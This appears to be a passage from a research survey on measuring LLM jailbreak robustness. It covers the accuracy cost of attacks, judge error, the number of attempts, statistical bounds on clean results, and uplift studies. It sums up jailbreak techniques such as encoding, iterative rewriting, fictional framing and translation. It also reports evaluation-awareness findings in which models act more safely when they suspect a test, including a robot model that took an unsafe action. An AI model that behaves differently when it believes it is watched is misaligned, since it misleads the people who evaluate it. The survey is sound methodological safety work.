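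The researchers then tested whether attacks reduce a model's ability, using 37 attacks in two experiments. In one, they applied the attacks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer these requests even without an attack, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. In the other, they applied the attacks to harmless general-knowledge questions, which GPT-4o would not normally refuse, and gave them to that model. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

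Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics. Some models received an instruction to refuse the subject, and others received training to refuse it. For a third test, the researchers reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's existing safeguards. They then attacked the refusals and compared accuracy:

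jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy under attack is measured only on the questions the model answered, so the tax doesn't rise just because an attack often fails. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, cut that accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced it. Retraining the model to answer again also largely preserved its accuracy, which supports Bhardwaj and Poria's preference for retraining on this point.

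Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore differ greatly in how much they helped an attacker. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when attacked. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 attacks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. The older Opus 4 lost far more under the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. One automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% and got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the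 time on every model that had them.

These results contradict the 2025 finding that more capable models do no better. Most of the 28 attacks disguised the request in a code, and stronger models are better at reading codes. Zhu and colleagues also used a different method, trying ten ways of asking the questions and keeping the best result for each attack, as a careful attacker might. They advise developers not to count on attacks making a model much less capable.

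The loss persists for some kinds of work. It was larger on questions that required more reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse lost 40% on average under some of the attacks.

Such differences can make equal attack success rates misleading. Suppose an attack gets answers to half of all harmful technical requests from both a small model and a large one, so its success rate is 50% on each. Without an attack, the small model would be right 60% of the time and the large one 85%. If they lose the same proportions of their accuracy as Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did on average, the small model would answer about 20% of the requests correctly (50% × 60% × 0.669) and the large one about 39% (50% × 85% × 0.923). An attacker would therefore get nearly twice as many correct answers from the large model.

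Accuracy matters more in some harm categories than in others. A wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure, but a hateful message can do harm even if it contains no correct facts. A probe that lowers a model's accuracy may therefore exaggerate the danger in chemistry while measuring hate speech fairly well.

### When a model recognises a test

A probe can also change the result if the model recognizes it as a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness." *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

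Open models seem to be worse at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 of them to sort conversations into tests and real use. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Other models had often relied on format. When the researchers mixed test-like and casual formats across both kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to about chance.

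Whether a model recognises a test matters to a red-teamer only if it changes the response. Nayan and colleagues added different statements to 200 harmful requests and tried them on 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Since both statements lowered compliance, a model may simply respond more cautiously when a prompt draws attention to the consequences, whether or not it recognises a test.

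Other evidence comes from models that write, unprompted, in their reasoning before answering that they may be in a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked most like tests. In one episode, a model suspected a test, concluded that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid, and went ahead with the unsafe action.

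The purpose a model attributes to a test can greatly affect whether it complies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B's compliance rate on FORTRESS requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which the effect of test awareness varied in size and direction from model to model. A fixed correction therefore could not remove the effect from every model's score.

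### Whether awareness causes refusal

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment that tried to directly suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. When researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This looks like strong evidence that awareness had been making the model behave well.

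In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the open reasoning model QwQ-32B and found neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity changed when the model wrote sentences such as "This appears to be a test." They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level of activity. Across the models and benchmarks they studied, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused less often, which is a reason for caution about probes that a model might recognize as tests.

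But the model refused less often even in responses where it wouldn't have mentioned a test. The written mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from a part of the neurons' output that directly contributes to refusal. When Feng and colleagues left that part in place, many of the refusals returned, while mentions of a test stayed rare.

Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is therefore an ambiguous check on a red-team result. If harmful answers increase afterwards, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised a test, or the intervention may have weakened its safeguards. The second possibility would be another failure of invariance, because a check meant to detect distortion would itself have changed the result.

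Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that monitoring only a model's output misses any awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer without any mention of a test.

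Awareness of being tested could also distort comparisons between models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that internal signs of recognition grew steadily with size across 15 models, although Nayan and colleagues found that size made little difference to how well models could identify tests when asked. Suppose two models would each give harmful answers to 20% of requests in real use. The first recognises 80% of tests and is half as likely to answer harmfully when it does, while the second never recognises them. The first would give harmful answers in 12% of tests and the second in 20%, even though they are equally dangerous to release.

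Test recognition is a less serious problem for attacks that criminals can copy. If a model refuses a well-known jailbreak because it looks like a test, it will probably also refuse a criminal who sends the same text. The result is more misleading when real misuse looks different from the test, as it may with plain requests or with agent tasks set in an obviously simulated office.

### What to report with a success rate

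Testers who use a probe to measure safeguards should report results for several wordings. The average shows how often safeguards fail on a typical attempt, and the share of requests for which they fail in at least one wording shows what a persistent user could get. Testers should also report whether the models rank in the same order under each wording. Using three wordings would triple the number of prompts in a design like the MLCommons one. A tester who needs only the average could avoid most of that increase by dividing the wordings among different requests, but would not learn whether rewording changes the result for individual requests.

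Testers also need to report answer quality. Where accuracy matters, they can apply each attack to harmless questions with known answers and publish the model's accuracy with and without the attack. The questions should be about as difficult as the harmful task, because an attack that barely affects recall may still disrupt reasoning. This comparison would also help explain results like those of the MLCommons models that did better under attack, since it would show whether a disguise had made the requests too hard to understand.

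To check whether a model recognises tests, testers can send the same request in two settings, one resembling a benchmark and the other ordinary use, and compare the rates of harmful answers. A difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognised a test, because the settings might affect its caution in other ways, but it would show that the benchmark result may not apply to ordinary use. Where the model's reasoning is visible, testers can also report how often it mentions a test. In the robot experiments, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions, so an outsider testing them would have to rely mainly on comparing the two settings.

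## What a score or a clean result can establish

Testers who report an attack success rate usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that one model is safer than another or that a model is safe enough to release. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates often don't support such conclusions.

They compare red-teaming with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but they matter to a doctor only as estimates for future patients. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but testers often don't specify what it estimates.

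### What the number estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers begin with a threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful, as an ideal expert would judge them. The distribution of goals describes which harmful requests are of interest and how common each is. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. Together with a rule for combining repeated attempts, these choices define a true probability of success. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the tester estimates it, using a sample of requests in place of the full distribution and a judge in place of the ideal expert.

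A fair comparison requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the two true probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each reported rate accurately estimates its true probability. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails the first requirement. A larger sample can't fix a failure of either requirement.

A large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, but this measure had poor validity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of them asked whether the model could do something but didn't ask it to do so. A high success rate on these requests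 is weak evidence that the models' safeguards failed.

Comparisons between harm categories have a similar problem, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A benchmark might combine easy requests on adult content with difficult ones on hate. The comparison would be sound if the requests in each category were a fair sample of what users actually ask, but few benchmarks select requests that way. With such a sample, the rates would show how often the system fails in practice.

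### Counting one attempt or many

The clearest failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues describe is in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. They generated 392 responses to each request with their own method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and had a judge decide whether it was harmful. They generated only one response per request with the older attack. The 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 31% is the chance that a single response is.

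If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so the success rate is 65% when one success in ten is enough. If each attempt has a 1% chance, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time. A tester could therefore report 1% or 98% for the same model and attack, depending on whether the score counts single attempts or sets of 392.

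Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition achieves alone. They sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison, unchanged, and collected 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the model's output highly random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for unchanged requests, from a single response to each, and 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreaks, which also had about 50 chances. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't precise. But most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model, so it isn't clear that their designs added anything to repeating the request.

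*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect at an ordinary setting. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests when each was tried once. When each was tried 100 times, it gave a harmful answer to half of them according to a language model judge, and to 42% according to an informal check by hand.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In the same study, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests to the Vicuna model, while one that sets the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. They also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

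A tester can't use the formula to calculate the success rate over many attempts from the single-attempt rate, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate is 10%. If every request has a 10% chance, ten attempts raise the rate to 65%. If one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do, the rate stays at 10% however many attempts are made. Chouldechova and colleagues found that making Llama 2's output more random left its single-attempt rate at about 20% except at the highest settings, but gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had none. The rate for the best of 49 attempts therefore rose considerably.

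Testers find more failures when they vary the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two kinds of attack, the best single version failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. Testers therefore need to report how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts, and to allow as many attempts for plain requests as for those that use an attack.

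### Errors that come from the judge

Even when two success rates are worth comparing, the judge may distort them differently. The rate a tester should expect to measure is:

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught × true rate) + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both respond harmfully half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rate of harmful responses is nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, because it catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

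In practice, judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

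The crudest judges search a response for refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and its success rate under this kind of judge was 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also considered how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second. Of the 50 responses the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English.

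A score still depends on how responses are judged when a capable language model replaces a word search. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* reports that the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful moved from 13.3% to 37.5% when the researcher reworded the judge's instructions, with the same responses and the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The phrasing mattered more than whether the instructions asked the judge to check each claim separately or give an overall verdict. Two versions with the same judging method and the same expert persona gave 13.3% and 33.3%.

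Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions of the instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points in the other six categories. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful, so the result gives more reason to doubt copyright scores than chemical weapons scores. No one labelled the responses by hand, so the study can't show which version was most accurate.

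Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models with two judges, a Llama model and a Qwen model. The judges' figures for how often models refused harmless requests were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but their figures for how often models complied with harmful requests were only weakly correlated (r = 0.356). On a test of hateful content, one judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a tenfold difference. The judges disagreed most about responses that gave partial or indirect help, or that began with a warning.

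One author checked 50 of the disagreements and reports siding with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. A person can't side with both judges where they disagree, so the two counts should total at most 50. They total 88, so this check doesn't establish which judge to trust.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger check against human labels, found worse results. It compared four specialised judges with human verdicts on responses to several attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy also differed between harm categories, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding judges does not guarantee accuracy. However, the human labels covered only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges usually get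 right, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than to all the responses in a typical test.

False alarms matter more when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, an attack on a model that never responds harmfully still has a 63% chance of at least one "success" in 100 independent attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of an attack that tries up to 10,000 slight random variations of a request. On one model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

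### How much a clean result proves

Kaur accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. She argues that testers can calculate, before running a test, what its result would prove. She focuses mainly on clean results, where a test finds no harmful responses.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model responds harmfully 1% of the time or only 0.5%. A single safe response has a probability of 0.99 if the higher rate is true and 0.995 if the lower one is. For n independent responses, the probabilities that all are safe are 0.99^n and 0.995^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

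likelihood ratio = (0.99 ÷ 0.995)^n

In general, it is (1 − higher rate) divided by (1 − lower rate), raised to the power n. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result is equally likely either way and so is no evidence at all. Each safe response reduces the ratio by about half a percent. To make the clean result ten times as likely under the lower rate, the ratio has to fall to 0.1:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.995) ≈ 457.1

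The tester therefore needs 458 clean trials. The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds someone gave the higher rate beforehand. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would end up at ten to one in favour of the lower rate, while someone who began at nine to one in favour of the higher rate would end up close to even.

The table shows how many clean trials it takes to favour half of a given harm rate over the full rate. This number is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so rarer harms require more trials.

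| Harm rate | Twofold evidence | Tenfold evidence | Hundredfold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, with its 520 requests, is large enough for a clean result to give tenfold evidence at a harm rate of 1%. At 0.1%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs hundredfold evidence under Kaur's rule.

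Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget its "evidential ceiling". With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't shift the odds even twofold if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring or regrouping the same responses can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no new information about the model. She doesn't claim that help with biological weapons, or any other harm, is this rare, since nobody has good estimates. But if a harm is this rare, a developer would need some other kind of evidence that the model is safe.

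Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. For a test with 520 requests and a harm rate of 1%, she calculates that a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer hypothesis at this rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 trials, so finding only one suggests a lower rate. In a test of this size, a single failure supports the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

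A reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no clean result can disprove this. A tester who only wants an example to show that a safeguard can fail doesn't need a meaningful success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism.

Kaur's own figures support the sceptics on comparisons between models. A tester needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. With AdvBench, the tester would detect it 23% of the time, and with HarmBench, 19%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a model's failure rate is low but far too small to show which of two good models is safer.

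### Why a probe that breaks every model proves nothing

The same reasoning applies to searches for jailbreaks, retraining and any other probe. Let q₁ be the chance that a probe gets harmful output from a badly guarded model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from a well-guarded one. Kaur measures the evidence from one trial in which the probe fails as:

discrimination = |log₂((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))|

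Evidence from a test can be measured in bits, and each bit in a model's favor doubles the odds that it is well guarded. Suppose an expert red-teaming campaign fails against 90% of well-guarded models and 10% of badly guarded ones. One failed campaign then multiplies those odds by nine. That is 3.17 bits, about as much as 4,400 clean responses provide if well-guarded models respond harmfully 0.05% of the time and badly guarded ones 0.1%.

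If the campaign instead breaks 85% of well-guarded models, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it breaks 90% of both groups, neither a failure nor a success shifts the odds, because the likelihood ratio for a success, q₁ ÷ q₀, is also 1. A probe that breaks every model has q₁ and q₀ both equal to 100%, so repeating it adds no information. Bhardwaj and Poria's retraining comes close to this case, since it left all seven models with similar scores.

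FAR.AI's failure to find universal jailbreaks for some models is some evidence of stronger safeguards, because the same searches broke Grok and Gemini. To calculate how strong that evidence is, testers would need to know how often the searches break models known to be badly guarded. Kaur calls for such a reference model, or positive control, and says developers often build one but almost never report how often their tests succeed against it. If the model under test recognises the test and behaves more cautiously than the reference model, the calculation will overstate the evidence.

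The tester also has to count trials correctly. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the last response, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A new trial would start from the beginning, with a different tester who knew nothing of the earlier attempts. The 569,000 queries in Anthropic's bounty programme therefore can't count as 569,000 independent trials in her formula.

### One bound for all categories and one for each

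A clean result also puts an upper limit on the failure rate, even when there is no particular lower rate to compare it with. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

MLCommons's set of plain requests has 264 items, 24 in each of eleven categories. If a model passed all of them, the upper bound on its overall failure rate would be about 1.1%. The upper bound for any one category would be about 11.7%, because only 24 items test it.

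The two bounds are compatible because the overall rate is an average across categories. If fraud were one of the eleven categories, a model that failed on 11% of fraud requests and on nothing else would have an overall failure rate of 1% and a 6% chance of passing all 264 tests. After a clean result, a developer could correctly say that the failure rate was below about 1.1% for the test's mix of requests, but a bank worried about fraud could rule out only failure rates above 11.7% on fraud requests.

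By Kaur's likelihood ratio, 264 clean trials favour an overall rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 3.8. The 24 trials in one category favour it by a factor of only 1.13, which is very weak evidence. To bring the upper bound down to 1% in every category, a tester would need 299 clean trials in each, or 3,289 in total. A bound of 0.1% would take nearly 33,000 trials in total. A single probe could make these extra trials unnecessary only if there were good evidence that failure rates in different categories are closely related.

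Testers also need to be careful about which clean categories they report. If all eleven are clean, the bound of 11.7% applies even to the worst of them. But if the true failure rate is 11.7% in every category, each has a 5% chance of a clean result, and there is a 43% chance that at least one of the eleven will be clean. A developer who advertised only that category would be presenting a lucky result as evidence that the safeguards work.

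The bounds also assume a perfect judge. If the judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses, as the MLCommons judge did on human-labelled examples, the true upper bounds would be about 1.35% overall and 14% for each category. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe model would get a clean result on 264 requests only 7% of the time, so testers who want to report a clean result will usually have to check the flagged responses by hand.

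### When the trials are not independent

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that for a given failure rate, one safe response doesn't make the next more likely. This assumption holds less well in real tests, which reuse templates, paraphrases and seed requests. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a close variant, so the second refusal adds less evidence than the first.

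Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If requests come in groups of m related prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In the MLCommons design, each of the 24 seed requests in a category appears with eleven different attacks, for a total of 264 prompts per category. If ρ, the correlation between results for the same request, is 0.1, those prompts are equivalent to about 132 independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 44, and if results for the same request always match, to only 24. Kaur warns that using the effective number of trials in the upper-bound formula gives an approximation, and recommends statistical methods that model the dependence directly.

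Reports often leave out what a reader needs to make the correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which says that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. A reader therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response, or how strongly the five responses to each prompt were related.

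Even independent trials measure only how a model handles requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real messages. A model with a clean result could still fail often on a kind of request that is rare in the benchmark but common in practice. However, the real messages came from ordinary conversations, which a benchmark of attacks isn't supposed to resemble. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and thinks building one is more important than enlarging the benchmarks.

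### Harmful text and added ability to do harm

Someone could meet all of these statistical conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as a model produces harmful text. They rarely ask whether a person could use that text to do harm, or whether the same person could have managed just as well with a search engine. The researchers propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", the increase in what a person can do with the model compared with what they could do using existing tools:

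uplift ratio = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with it as without it. If people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the risk, since an increase from 1% to 5% and one from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5. Readers also need the two underlying scores.

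An experiment needs at least three conditions. In the first, people work without the AI but with ordinary resources such as web search. In the second, people work with the AI, and in the third, the AI works alone. The third condition shows whether people and the model achieve more together or people just pass on the model's answers. Because researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, they use safer tasks that require similar skills, and must show that performance on those tasks predicts performance on the dangerous ones.

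Attack success rate does not reliably indicate uplift. A model that repeats information about explosives found in any library book would have a high attack success rate but an uplift ratio near 1. Another model might answer only one harmful request in fifty, but that answer could supply the step an attacker couldn't work out alone. For hate or harassment, uplift would mean producing more messages, or more persuasive ones, rather than doing something previously impossible.

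The existing uplift studies are too small and too varied to replace red-teaming. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, mostly about biological or chemical weapons, and several don't report how many people took part. The uplift ratio was 0.94 in a study that compared 15 teams planning a biological attack and 1.15 in an OpenAI study with 25 people in each condition. Neither differed significantly from 1. Anthropic reported a significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but in its later study of a similar task, the ratio for the same model was 1.5 and not significant.

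These studies also take months, while companies release new models much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting uplift from cheaper benchmark scores and running a new human study only when the prediction passes a threshold. They expect different harms to need different predictors, with biology exams more useful for biological risk and programming tests for hacking. A red-team probe could be a predictor, but researchers would first need enough uplift studies in each harm category to check its predictions. Of the nine public evaluations, only one concerns cybersecurity, and none concerns fraud, hate or self-harm.
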